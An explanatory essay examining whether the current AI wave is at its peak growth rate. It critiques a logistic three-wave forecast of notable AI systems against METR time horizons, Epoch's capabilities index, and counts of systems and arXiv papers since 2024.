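# Is the current AI wave near its peak growth rate, and what do forecasts of a plateau rest on?

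## What would it mean for AI to be at its peak growth rate?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has moved in waves since the 1950s. Two periods of rapid growth each gave way to a slump. A third is under way, based on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data). Its best-known products are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series. To predict how long this wave will last, forecasters often fit a curve to some yearly measure of AI's growth and extend it into the future. The prediction depends heavily on the shape they choose, because an exponential curve rises ever faster without limit, while an S-shaped curve rises fast for a while and then levels off.

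*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses S-shaped curves and a count of well-known AI systems to conclude that the current wave grew fastest around 2024 and will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental innovation starts a new one. Test scores seem to point the other way. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the capability scores of models from the developer Anthropic had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because they measure different quantities. Whether AI is at its peak growth rate depends on which quantity is measured and on what "growth rate" means.

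### Speed, proportional growth and acceleration

Growth in a quantity, such as the number of people who use a product, can be measured in three ways. *Speed* is the amount the quantity gains per year, say 10 million users. The *proportional growth rate* is that gain as a share of the current level, so 10 million new users a year is 100 percent growth for a product with 10 million users and 1 percent for a product with a billion. *Acceleration* is the change in speed from one year to the next. In calculus terms, speed is the first derivative, acceleration is the second, and the proportional growth rate is the first derivative divided by the level.

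People who say that AI is growing exponentially usually mean that it grows by a constant percentage each year. On such a curve, the absolute amount of growth increases every year and never peaks. Jin and colleagues look for a peak in the absolute rate of growth. They take the first derivative of their fitted curve, which they call the speed of AI development, and find the year in which it is highest.

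### The logistic curve

Their S-shape is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised in the 1830s as a model of population growth. Its formula is

L(t) = K / (1 + exp(-(t - M)/w))

where L(t) is the level at time t. K is the ceiling, which the curve approaches and never passes. M is the midpoint, the date at which the level reaches half of K. The time scale w, in years, stretches or squeezes the curve: double w, and every stage lasts twice as long.

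The reason for the S becomes clearer when one writes the speed in terms of the level:

speed = (L/w) × (1 - L/K)

In Verhulst's setting, L/w stands for breeding, because more animals produce more offspring. The term in brackets is the unfilled share of the ceiling, which shrinks as the animals compete for food and space. Growth is almost exponential early on, when the bracket is close to 1, and slows towards zero as the bracket approaches 0. Dividing both sides by L gives the proportional growth rate, (1/w) × (1 - L/K), which always falls as the level rises.

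With a ceiling of 100 and a time scale of one year, the numbers come out as follows.

| Years from midpoint | Level | Speed (per year) | Proportional growth rate (per year) | Acceleration (per year, each year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -3 | 5 | 4.5 | 95% | +4.1 |
| -1 | 27 | 19.7 | 73% | +9.1 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 0 |
| +1 | 73 | 19.7 | 27% | -9.1 |
| +3 | 95 | 4.5 | 5% | -4.1 |

Speed peaks at the midpoint, which is the curve's inflection point. The proportional growth rate falls from the beginning and has halved by the midpoint. Acceleration is greatest about 1.3 years before the midpoint, at a level of 21. At a level of 35, then, growth is faster than ever, although the percentage rate is down by a third and acceleration has passed its maximum.

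(The steady fall in the proportional rate holds for a single logistic curve that starts from zero. Where a new wave rises on top of an old one that has flattened, the percentage growth of the total can climb for some years before it drops.)

An exponential curve that starts out the same way is hard to tell apart from the logistic curve at first. Three years before the logistic curve's midpoint, the exponential curve is at 5.0 and the logistic curve is at 4.7. At the midpoint they are at 100 and 50, and three years later they are at about 2,000 and 95. The exponential curve has no inflection point, so its growth never peaks. Saying that AI is now at its peak growth rate therefore implies that its growth is not exponential, at least on the measure in question.

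### What is growing?

Jin and colleagues mainly use a cumulative count of notable AI systems since 1950, and they check the result against a cumulative count of AI papers. The speed of a cumulative count is the number of new items per year, so "fastest around 2024" means that, on the fitted curve, more notable systems appear around 2024 than in any other year of the wave. Each system adds one to the total, however capable it is. If a few companies began releasing fewer but much stronger models, the field would be past its peak, but perhaps only by this measure.

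Users and money are also fairly easy to count. The number of users can't exceed the number of people, so some kind of S-curve is very likely, and the open question is its timing. Money has no such obvious limit. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* calls economic indicators the least bad summary of AI progress, because what customers will pay for an upgraded model shows what the upgrade is worth to them, even if it doesn't show how much more capable the model is. But economic indicators don't all show the same trend. The essay notes that AI companies' revenue and capital spending have grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment remains hard to detect.

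Most people mean capability, which is the hardest of these to measure. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which a model scores between 0 and 100 percent. Progress on a benchmark must slow near the top, however fast AI is improving. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* shows this with GDPval, a benchmark that compares models with human experts. Another writer had fitted an exponential curve to five GDPval scores, with a doubling time of 237 days. That curve would have passed 100 percent in April 2026 and had AI beating the experts an impossible 110 percent of the time by the summer. The essay is right that such a curve has to bend, but it also takes the bend as evidence that AI itself is improving more slowly. That does not follow, because the 100 percent limit comes from the test, and AI can keep improving after it reaches full marks.

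Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Comparing the speed of progress in 2020 with that in 2026 therefore requires a measure with a higher ceiling, and most of the argument about AI's pace now relies on METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's capabilities index.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines an AI model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes with 50 percent success. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they need. AI agents then attempt each task six times. For each model, METR fits a curve of the chance of success against human working time and finds the task length at which that chance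 is one half. (This curve is logistic too, but it runs over task length and is unrelated to an S-curve over calendar years.) METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works, and that agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

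Measurements of a model's time horizon are rough. METR (2026) puts the historical error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when the tasks involved operating a computer by sight. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. The horizon's growth rate looks more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. A plausible systematic error in those times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis.

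A steady doubling time doesn't prove steady progress, because some doublings may be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes a human. They did not assume that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time, and found that it hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

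It is also unclear which work the tasks represent. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) cites data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Naam adds that METR knows about this gap and is working to improve its benchmarks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities in the update still follow an exponential trend, but models do worse on tasks that require judgment.

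The **Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which measures how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + exp(-a(C - D))), and Epoch AI fits these values jointly to all the known scores. Models tested on both old, easy benchmarks and new, hard ones make it possible to place the rest on the same scale. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. The zero is also arbitrary, so GPT-5 is not "15 percent better" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a proportional growth rate of the ECI has no meaning. Its speed and acceleration are meaningful if a point represents the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale, which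 Epoch AI says is true in theory. *General capability* disputes this because the size of a point depends on the assumed link between capability and score, and a change in the kinds of benchmarks people build can look like a change in the pace of AI.

The same history can look different on these two scales. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If the ECI rises by a steady 10 points a year, its speed is constant and shows neither a boom nor a peak. At that ratio, the time horizon quadruples each year, so its speed in minutes per year keeps climbing.

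When even a real inflection point occurs depends on the scale used to measure progress. If the ECI gained a total of 100 points along a logistic curve, and every 5 points still doubled the horizon, the index would grow fastest after 50 points. The horizon's yearly gain in minutes would keep increasing until the index had gained about 93. A forecaster using the index could therefore correctly report a peak in growth long before one using the horizon could.

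*General capability* questions whether any one scale is the true one, and gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, which had one of 719. If minutes measured capability, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Few people would accept that, which is a reason to treat a peak or a surge as a property of a named measure until several different measures agree.

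### Slower growth and no growth

If AI is at the midpoint of a logistic curve in some measure that matters, half of its growth in that measure is still to come. In the example above, the level goes from 50 to 95 in the three years after the peak, and one year after the peak it is rising exactly as fast as one year before it. Similarly, Jin and colleagues expect the total number of well-known AI systems in 2040 to be about twice that of 2023, which would mean about as much growth in under twenty years as in the seventy before. The "decline" they predict can only be in the number of systems added each year, because a cumulative total cannot go down.

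A slowdown need not lead to a plateau, either. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Suppose growth fell back to threefold a year, a severe slowdown in proportional terms. The horizon's speed, in hours gained per year, would drop by about half at first. About eight months later, the horizon would have doubled and its speed would be back to its earlier level.

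A plateau is a period in which the measure hardly rises. A logistic curve has no particular date at which this starts, so the forecaster has to pick a cut-off. Jin and colleagues divide the curve into stages, each about 1.8 times w long. The stage after the midpoint is "maturity", and the next is "saturation". In the example, maturity ends at a level of 86, when speed is still about half its peak, and saturation ends at 97, when speed is down to about a tenth of its peak. Growth could reasonably be said to "level off" at either point. On the curves Jin and colleagues fitted, the years 2035 to 2040 fall near the end of saturation, but they had to estimate the ceilings, midpoints and time scales from data that stop in 2023.

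## How does a curve fitted to AI's history give a peak in 2024 and a plateau by 2040?

The forecaster Theodore Modis looked for a peak in this way before Jin and colleagues did. In 2002 he fitted a logistic curve to the dates of historical milestones and predicted that the rate of change in people's lives would soon begin to fall. Twenty years later, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he pointed out that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he had seen none. The logistic trend put the next one at around 2033. This method's weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as a milestone. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* treats AI as the latest of 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, so one has arrived well before 2033. Modis still concludes there that complexity is peaking around now, and in *The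 Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) he again suggests that novelty may soon begin to slow.

A yearly count of AI systems leaves less to the forecaster's judgement than a list of milestones does. But one S-curve can't describe a field that has boomed and slumped. In the 1990s Perrin Meyer and Jesse Ausubel of Rockefeller University developed a method for things that grow, stall and grow again, which adds together several logistic curves, one for each wave. They called these curves "loglets". Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, fitted such a model to the number of transistors per square millimetre on Intel's chips between 1959 and 2013. Two waves, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008, described the data better than two phases of exponential growth. Six waves fitted better still, so the number of waves was not obvious from the data.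 Jin and colleagues apply the same kind of model to AI and take the number of waves from the usual history of the field, which has three booms and two slumps.

### Three waves of AI systems

Their cumulative count of notable AI systems has 60 yearly values between 1950 and 2023. They took it from the statistics website Our World in Data, which gets it from Epoch AI. Their model is

L(t) = a₁ / (1 + exp(-(t - m₁)/w₁)) + a₂ / (1 + exp(-(t - m₂)/w₂)) + a₃ / (1 + exp(-(t - m₃)/w₃))

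where each wave has its own ceiling a, midpoint m and time scale w. The fit produced these values:

| Wave | Ceiling (systems) | Midpoint | Time scale w (years) | Start and end of the wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.20 | 1957.25 | 2.25 | 1950–1965 |
| Second | 63.44 | 1993.25 | 7.32 | 1967–2020 |
| Third | 1,664.85 | 2024.46 | 4.33 | 2009–2040 |

At its fastest, the third wave adds 96 systems a year, more than the first two waves add in total. The model uses several curves to account for AI's past slumps, but its forecast depends almost entirely on the last curve.

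The second wave's midpoint is also odd, because it means the curve rises fastest during or just after a slump. Histories of AI usually place the second boom in the 1980s and the slump after it in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A separate fit for academic systems puts the midpoint in 1986, which matches this history better.

Jin and colleagues find the nine numbers by least squares, using the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm. It starts from a guess, squares the gap between the curve and the data in each year, and adds up the squares. It then adjusts the nine numbers to make the sum smaller, and repeats until further adjustments no longer reduce it. Squaring gives recent years most of the weight because their counts are much larger. An error of 1 percent in 2023 is about 8 systems, which adds as much to the sum as missing half of the entire first wave in one early year.

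The third wave's midpoint is about a year and a half after the last data point. A fit can still locate it because a logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls in a straight line as the level rises, reaching zero at the ceiling. On the fitted curve, the third wave had 168 systems in 2015 and was growing by 20.8 percent a year. In 2023 it had 693 and was growing by 13.5 percent. A straight line through these two growth rates, plotted against the number of systems, reaches zero at 1,665 systems, the ceiling in the table. The curve reaches the midpoint, 832 systems, in mid-2024.

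The peak in 2024 therefore depends on how far percentage growth had fallen by 2023, and a small error in the 2023 growth rate would shift it. If the third wave had been growing by 15 percent that year instead of 13.5, the same straight line would give a ceiling of about 2,060 systems and a midpoint in 2026.

The recent counts may be too low. Epoch AI selects the systems by hand, and BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investor presentation, reproduces a warning from Stanford University's AI Index that academic work can take years to gain recognition. If some systems from 2021 to 2023 were still missing when Jin and colleagues took the data, growth would appear to slow more than it did, and the fitted peak would come too early. Our World in Data's *Share of notable AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2024) says that systems since 2020 are selected partly by subjective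 judgement, because there is less information about their impact. That could bias the count in either direction.

### From the midpoint to 2040

Jin and colleagues borrow their rule for when a wave is over from statistics. The speed of a logistic curve, plotted against time, is bell-shaped, and the width of a bell-shaped curve is often measured by its standard deviation, sigma. (The paper calls it the variance, which is properly the square of this number.) For a logistic curve

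sigma = π × w / √3

With w = 4.33 years, sigma is 7.86 years. In the paper, a wave lasts from two sigma before its midpoint to two sigma after, so the third wave runs from 2009 to 2040. Its saturation stage ends in 2040, when the wave is at 97 percent of its ceiling and growing at a tenth of its peak rate.

The date of the plateau depends on the cut-off. Burg and Ausubel measure the length of a wave from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, which would end the third wave of AI in 2034. A 99 percent cut-off would end it in 2044. Jin and colleagues put the plateau "between 2035 and 2040" but do not derive 2035. That year may come from their fit to AI papers, for which the two-sigma rule gives 2036.

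The fitted curve adds about 28 systems in 2035, as many as in 2014, when deep learning was already booming. Those 28 systems would increase the total by less than 2 percent, compared with 14 percent in 2014, so 2035 is more of a late slowdown than a plateau. By 2040 the curve adds 10 systems a year, or 0.6 percent, which is a plateau by most standards.

The growth rate barely changes near its peak. On the fitted curve, the number of systems grows by 93 a year in 2023 and by 96 a year at the midpoint, where growth is fastest. That difference is smaller than the ordinary variation in such a count.

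The model would show a plateau whatever the data, because a sum of logistic curves always has a ceiling. The fit determines only the ceiling's height and when the curve approaches it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a new wave could begin before the plateau, but their model has no fourth curve to represent one.

### Papers, chips and internet users

As a check, Jin and colleagues fitted a single logistic curve to the cumulative number of AI papers on the preprint site arXiv from 2008 to 2023. The curve's midpoint was 2024.88, close to the main fit's 2024.46. It had a ceiling of about 389,000 papers and put the end of growth in 2036.

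This agreement is some evidence that research activity was growing less exponentially by 2023. It is weaker evidence for the date of the peak, because both data sets stop in the same year and both fits assume the same shape. The results for individual fields are also much less tidy:

| Field of the papers | Fitted midpoint |
|---|---|
| Data structures and algorithms | 2018.9 |
| Computer vision | 2022.0 |
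| Computation and language | 2022.2 |
| Cryptography and security | 2022.7 |
| Software engineering | 2024.8 |
| Robotics | 2025.1 |
| Machine learning | 2025.3 |
| Human-computer interaction | 2027.0 |

The midpoints are spread over eight years. The fitted curve for computation and language, the field that includes most research on large language models, puts peak growth in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

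For their other check, Jin and colleagues fitted logistic curves to stand-ins for two things AI needs in order to grow. They used the number of internet users for the supply of training data, and the average number of transistors in new graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run, for computing power. Both curves approach saturation after 2035. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that data and computing power will become tighter bottlenecks at about the time the third wave ends.

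The curve for internet users is believable, at least as a forecast of users, but the transistor curve is more doubtful. It treats 40 years of chip-making as one wave, whereas Burg and Ausubel's best fit for Intel's chips had six. In each wave, density typically rose about tenfold and then stalled for at least three years. Someone who fitted one logistic curve during any of those stalls could have forecast the end of progress in chips. The supply of computing power also depends on how many chips companies buy, not just on the number of transistors per chip.

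### The case against a single exponential

Jin and colleagues compared their model with four other curves. For the total number of systems, the results were as follows.

| Curve | Typical error (systems) | Average percentage error | R² | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three logistic curves | 3.8 | 3% | 0.9996 | 168.55 |
| Log-periodic power law | 3.9 | 15% | 0.9995 | 168.88 |
| One logistic curve | 21 | 50% | 0.9847 | 371.08 |
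| Exponential | 40 | 35% | 0.9452 | 443.68 |
| Polynomial | 48 | 122% | 0.9231 | 467.94 |

(The typical error is the square root of the paper's reduced chi-square. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. The AIC, or Akaike information criterion, combines the size of the errors with a penalty for every adjustable number in the formula, so that a complicated curve does not win merely by being flexible. Lower is better.)

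The paper's best argument is the gap between the first and fourth rows. The number of AI systems plainly has not grown by a constant percentage. On the three-wave curve, the total grew by about 2 percent a year in 1970, 5 percent in 2000 and 15 percent in 2018. AI's slumps also make it hard to maintain that the field has followed one exponential since the 1950s. Anyone who predicts a "technological singularity", at which AI improves itself ever faster, by extending such an exponential is relying on a curve that never described the past. The fitted fall in percentage growth between 2015 and 2023 also supports the paper's view, provided that the counts for those years are roughly complete.

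But the comparison leaves out the alternative that matters most for the forecast, a model with two logistic waves followed by an exponential third. Jin and colleagues report no test of this model for AI systems. They do compare logistic and exponential curves for the cumulative number of papers about large language models, where the logistic curve had the higher R², but that is a different and much shorter series.

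The paper's exponential curve seems to have had only one adjustable number, since its published scores match the paper's own formulas only in that case. An exponential normally has at least two, a starting level and a growth rate, and the three-wave model had nine. With a second adjustable number, the exponential would probably have fit somewhat better, though the slumps would still have hurt its fit.

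### A rival curve without a peak

The log-periodic power law does almost exactly as well as the three-wave model. Their AICs differ by 0.33, and statisticians usually treat a difference of less than 2 as a tie.

Physicists developed this curve to describe bubbles in financial markets. *Verification and Validation of Log-Periodic Power Law Models* (2021) gives the standard form:

s(t) = A + B(t_c - t)^m + C(t_c - t)^m × cos(ω ln(t_c - t) - ψ)

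Here t_c is a critical date, such as the end of a bubble. The B term makes the curve rise ever more steeply as that date approaches, and the C term adds wobbles that come faster and faster. In stock markets the exponent m usually lies between 0 and 1. As *Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2015 Chinese Stock Market Bubble* (2019) explains, the price then stays finite at the critical date, but the curve has a singularity there because its slope becomes infinite. If m were negative, the curve itself would go to infinity. According to *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2011), the formula holds only up to the critical date, which may bring a crash or merely a change in the average growth rate.

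Jin and colleagues do not give the version of the formula they used, its exponent or its critical date. The only source they cite for it is *Log-periodic self-similarity*, by Drożdż, Grümmer and colleagues, which does not specify the exponent, so we cannot tell whether the fitted curve ends at a finite number of AI systems. Either way, the curve steepens without limit as it approaches the critical date, apart from its wobbles, so it has no inflection point like the one that Jin and colleagues find in 2024.

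Nobody should expect the number of AI systems to follow such a curve for long, because companies and universities can't release infinitely many systems in a year. Still, the near-tie weakens the argument for a peak in 2024. That argument rests on how well the three-wave curve fits the past, and a curve that implies a completely different future fits about equally well.

Two results favour the three-wave model. Its average percentage error is much smaller than its rival's, 3 percent against 15, mostly because it better fits the early decades, when the counts were low. It also has the lower AIC for academia, industry and collaborations between the two, with a wide margin for academia (86.80 against 156.55). However, the rival's scores are not entirely trustworthy. For collaborations, the rival's average squared error is nine times that of the three-wave model's two-wave counterpart, yet both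 have an R² of 0.9993. At least one of those figures is probably a misprint.

### Two forecasts from the same data

Jin and colleagues also fit separate curves to systems from academia, systems from industry, and collaborations in which each side supplied at least 30 percent of the authors. The third wave's midpoint is 2017.6 for academia, 2022.8 for industry and 2021.7 for collaborations. The larger problem is that all three come before the midpoint for the total, 2024.5.

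That can't be right if the total is the sum of the sectors. All three sector curves are growing more slowly after 2022.8, so their sum must be too. The published curves leave no room for a fourth group of systems whose later growth could explain the mismatch, although a later edition of the data from Our World in Data does list research collectives and non-profit organisations separately. The three sector curves add up to 244 systems in 2015 and 768 in 2023, and the curve for the total gives 244 and 771.

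The two versions agree about the past and then part ways:

| | One fit to the total | Sum of the three sector fits |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in 2015 | 244 | 244 |
| Systems in 2023 | 771 | 768 |
| Fastest growth | mid-2024 | first half of 2022 |
| Systems in 2040 | about 1,700 | about 1,250 |
| Ceiling | 1,743 | 1,255 |
| Speed falls to a tenth of its peak | 2040 | 2034 |

Both columns use the same systems, years and method, and differ only in adding up the systems before or after fitting the curves. This choice moves the peak by about two years and the plateau by six, and makes the ceiling more than a quarter lower in the second column. The number of AI systems more than doubles between 2023 and 2040 in the first column and grows by about 60 percent in the second.

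The sector version is not necessarily better. Its academic curve bends early, perhaps partly because academic work takes time to become well known. The sector version also ends in a plateau, which comes earlier. Comparing the versions gives a rough minimum for the uncertainty in the forecast, since changes to the data or the shape of the curve would add to it.

### The missing uncertainty

The paper's own estimate of the uncertainty is far smaller. Jin and colleagues draw a 95 percent confidence band around the forecast, using the formula

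S = √( σ² × [1/n + (x - x̄)² / Σxᵢ²] )

where σ² is the average squared error of the fit (a different sigma from the one that measures the length of a wave), n is the number of data points, x is the year of the forecast and x̄ is the average year in the data. This is the formula for a straight line. It allows for some uncertainty about the height and slope of the line, and takes for granted that the line is straight. It contains nothing about the ceiling, midpoint or time scale of a logistic curve, which are the uncertain things here. With the published errors, the band comes to at most about 3 systems in either direction in 2040. The two forecasts in the table above differ by about 450.

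Burg and Ausubel instead used the bootstrap, which refits the model to many resampled versions of the data to see how much the estimates vary. This gave them a range for each ceiling and midpoint. Applying it to the AI data would at least show whether ceilings of 1,300 or 2,500 are compatible with the counts up to 2023.

Even a bootstrap can give too narrow a range when the data are cumulative. If Epoch AI overlooks ten systems in 2012, every total from 2012 onwards is ten too low, so the errors in successive years are not independent, although least squares assumes they are. Running totals are also much smoother than yearly numbers, so almost any rising curve will follow them fairly closely. The polynomial in the comparison was wrong by 122 percent on average and still had an R² of 0.92, so the R² of 0.9996 is less impressive than it sounds. Burg and Ausubel did not report R², because they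 consider it inappropriate for nonlinear models.

Epidemiologists have measured how overconfident estimates can be when models are fitted to cumulative data. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, simulated 500 epidemics at each of three levels of measurement error. When they fitted a standard model to the cumulative case counts, the 99 percent confidence interval contained the true transmission rate only about 25 percent of the time. The fits looked excellent because accumulation had smoothed away most of the noise. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* found the same pattern in published models of that epidemic, where the typical confidence interval was about 85 percent narrower in models that used cumulative counts.

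The exact figures may not apply to AI systems, which do not spread like a virus, but the statistical mistake is the same. King and colleagues advise against ever fitting models to cumulative data. For AI, one could instead fit the bell-shaped speed curve to the number of new systems each year. A peak would then have to show up in the yearly numbers, and the scatter around the curve would give a more realistic idea of how precisely anyone can date it.

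Jin and colleagues also fitted the curve to all the data up to 2023 and kept none back to test it, so all the scores in their comparison are in-sample, meaning they were calculated on the same data used for fitting. They could, for example, have fitted the model to the data up to 2018 and checked its forecast for the next five years. They plan instead to update the parameters every year with new data.

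## Have systems, papers, investment and users slowed since 2024?

The years since 2023 are the first test of the forecast by Jin and colleagues. Their main curve adds about 95 notable AI systems a year from 2024 to 2026, and only half as many a year by 2032. If the third wave had instead kept growing at its 2023 rate of 13.5 percent a year (14.4 percent with compounding), it would have added about 100 systems in 2024, 115 in 2025 and 130 in 2026.

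Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, uses a later version of the same Epoch AI list. It counts 119 new notable models in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025.

The 2025 count almost exactly matches the logistic curve and is about 20 below the exponential. A count near 100 typically varies by about 10 by chance, so the shortfall is about twice the usual variation. The 2024 count fits both curves. At face value, the list mildly supports a peak, but an earlier and sharper one than Jin and colleagues fitted. Their curve is nearly flat from 2023 to 2026, while the count fell by a fifth in two years.

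### A correct total from incorrect parts

The match looks less impressive when the total is split by sector. Jin and colleagues fitted the sectors separately, and Stanford HAI breaks down the 2025 count by sector.

| Sector | New systems in 2025 on the fitted curve | New systems counted for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 10 | 1 |
| Industry | 48 | 87 |
| Collaborations | 19 | 5 |
| Other | no curve | 2 |
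| Sum of the sectors (before rounding) | 76 | 95 |
| Single curve for the total | 96 | 95 |

The fitted industry curve never rises above 52 systems a year, but companies released 87 in 2025. Output from academia and the collaborations fell much faster than their curves, and these opposite errors partly cancelled out. The single curve for the total predicted it correctly but doesn't show the main change of these years, which is that universities have almost stopped producing models that make the list.

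Academia is down to one system, so any further fall in the total has to come from companies. Their output may have stopped rising too, since the previous edition of the AI Index already put industry's share of the 2024 list at nearly 90 percent. But one flat year is very weak evidence, especially while the list for that year is still growing.

### How a count can bend while progress continues

Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list, and the new edition of the AI Index uses a snapshot from 12 February 2026, only six weeks after the end of the last year it covers. Later additions can raise a year's count substantially. In April 2025, the previous edition counted 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024. Stanford HAI now counts 50 and 30 for 2025 and reports that both countries released fewer than the year before. The 2024 counts must therefore have risen above 50 and 30, increasing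 the combined total by about half.

If revisions also raised the 2025 count by half, it would reach about 140, above both the value on the exponential curve and the current record of 119. Epoch AI may have caught up with its backlog, in which case the next revision will be smaller. Still, the first published count for a year is too unreliable to decide between curves that differ by 20 systems.

The criteria for a "notable" system also work differently for old and new models. According to Our World in Data's *Annual number of AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2025), a system must learn, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It must also have more than 1,000 citations, be historically important, make an important advance in the state of the art, or be used in a notable setting. Papers from 2025 have had only months to collect citations, so Epoch AI relies on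 judgement for recent systems. This favours companies' products, which people notice at once. Part of academia's fall to a single system may come from this difference, and that part could shrink as citations accumulate.

Company secrecy adds to the problem. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of their most demanding models, and that 80 of the 95 models from 2025 came without their training code. Epoch AI can often estimate the computing power behind a model from the hardware or, failing that, from its test scores. But outsiders can't count models that a company uses only internally.

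A few firms can also change the count by releasing more or fewer models, because OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42 of the 95.

Broader counts show that AI activity is still expanding, with no peak so far. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, people uploaded about 320,000 models in 2023, 750,000 in 2024 and 1.18 million in 2025, based on quarterly figures in the AI Index. Yearly uploads rose by about 430,000 both times, so the total number of models is growing faster each year, although the percentage increase in yearly uploads fell from 134 percent to 57 percent. The number of AI projects on the software site GitHub grew by 23.7 percent in 2025, to 5.6 million. Most of these models and projects are minor, and many models are small variations on existing ones, so the counts are little evidence about the leading systems.

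No full count for 2026 exists yet. Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026), a related series on models with very large training runs, warns that its 2026 data are incomplete.

### Papers have outrun their curve

The check on AI papers has fared worse than the main forecast. Jin and colleagues' curve for arXiv gives about 23,600 new AI papers in 2022 and 31,300 in 2025, a rise of a third, with the peak in late 2024. ArXiv publishes counts for computer science as a whole, but none that matches their selection of AI papers. *Article statistics for 2022* gives 70,084 computer-science papers for that year, and *Article statistics for 2025* gives 136,823, a rise of 95 percent.

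For the fitted curve to be right, AI's share of computer-science papers would have had to fall from 34 percent in 2022 to 23 percent in 2025, during an AI boom. If the share stayed at 34 percent, researchers posted about 46,000 AI papers in 2025, about 50 percent more than the curve's peak.

The yearly number of computer-science papers also grew faster, in both absolute and percentage terms. It rose by about 7,600, or 14 percent, a year from 2019 to 2022, and by about 22,000, or 25 percent, a year from 2022 to 2025. If the cumulative total were following a logistic curve and were near its midpoint, the yearly number would be levelling off instead.

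More papers don't necessarily mean more research, though, because language models have made papers much easier to write. An astrophysicist who chairs arXiv's science advisory council told Physics Today that some 300 volunteer moderators check that submissions are "not AI slop". Any slop they miss still adds to the paper count, which may therefore keep rising because AI has improved, even if the science in the papers hasn't improved.

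The AI Index takes its own count of AI publications from OpenAlex, a database that also covers journals, books and conferences, and this count has grown more slowly. It rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, an average of 9 percent a year, but by only 6.3 percent in 2024. The percentage growth rate was falling, as it would on a logistic curve. But the number of publications per year was still rising, so the absolute growth of the cumulative total had not yet peaked.

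arXiv's listings don't test the fitted curve for machine learning. The curve levels off at a total of about 54,100 papers, with a peak of about 6,300 a year. *Authors and titles for January 2026* (2026), arXiv's monthly list for machine learning, has 3,460 entries. At that rate, arXiv would list 54,100 papers in 16 months. But the curve implies only about 13,700 papers up to 2023, far fewer than arXiv held in that category, so Jin and colleagues must have counted something narrower.

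The most recent months are hard to interpret. Computer-science submissions to arXiv were 17 percent below their October 2025 level in November and 21 percent below it in December. Some decline is normal at that time of year, but the declines in 2019 were smaller, at 4 and 15 percent. At the end of October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer-science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, which probably explains part of the difference. *Authors and titles for January 2026* (2026), arXiv's list for all of computer science, had 10,471 entries by 28 January, compared with 9,602 for the whole of January 2025.

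### Investment is accelerating

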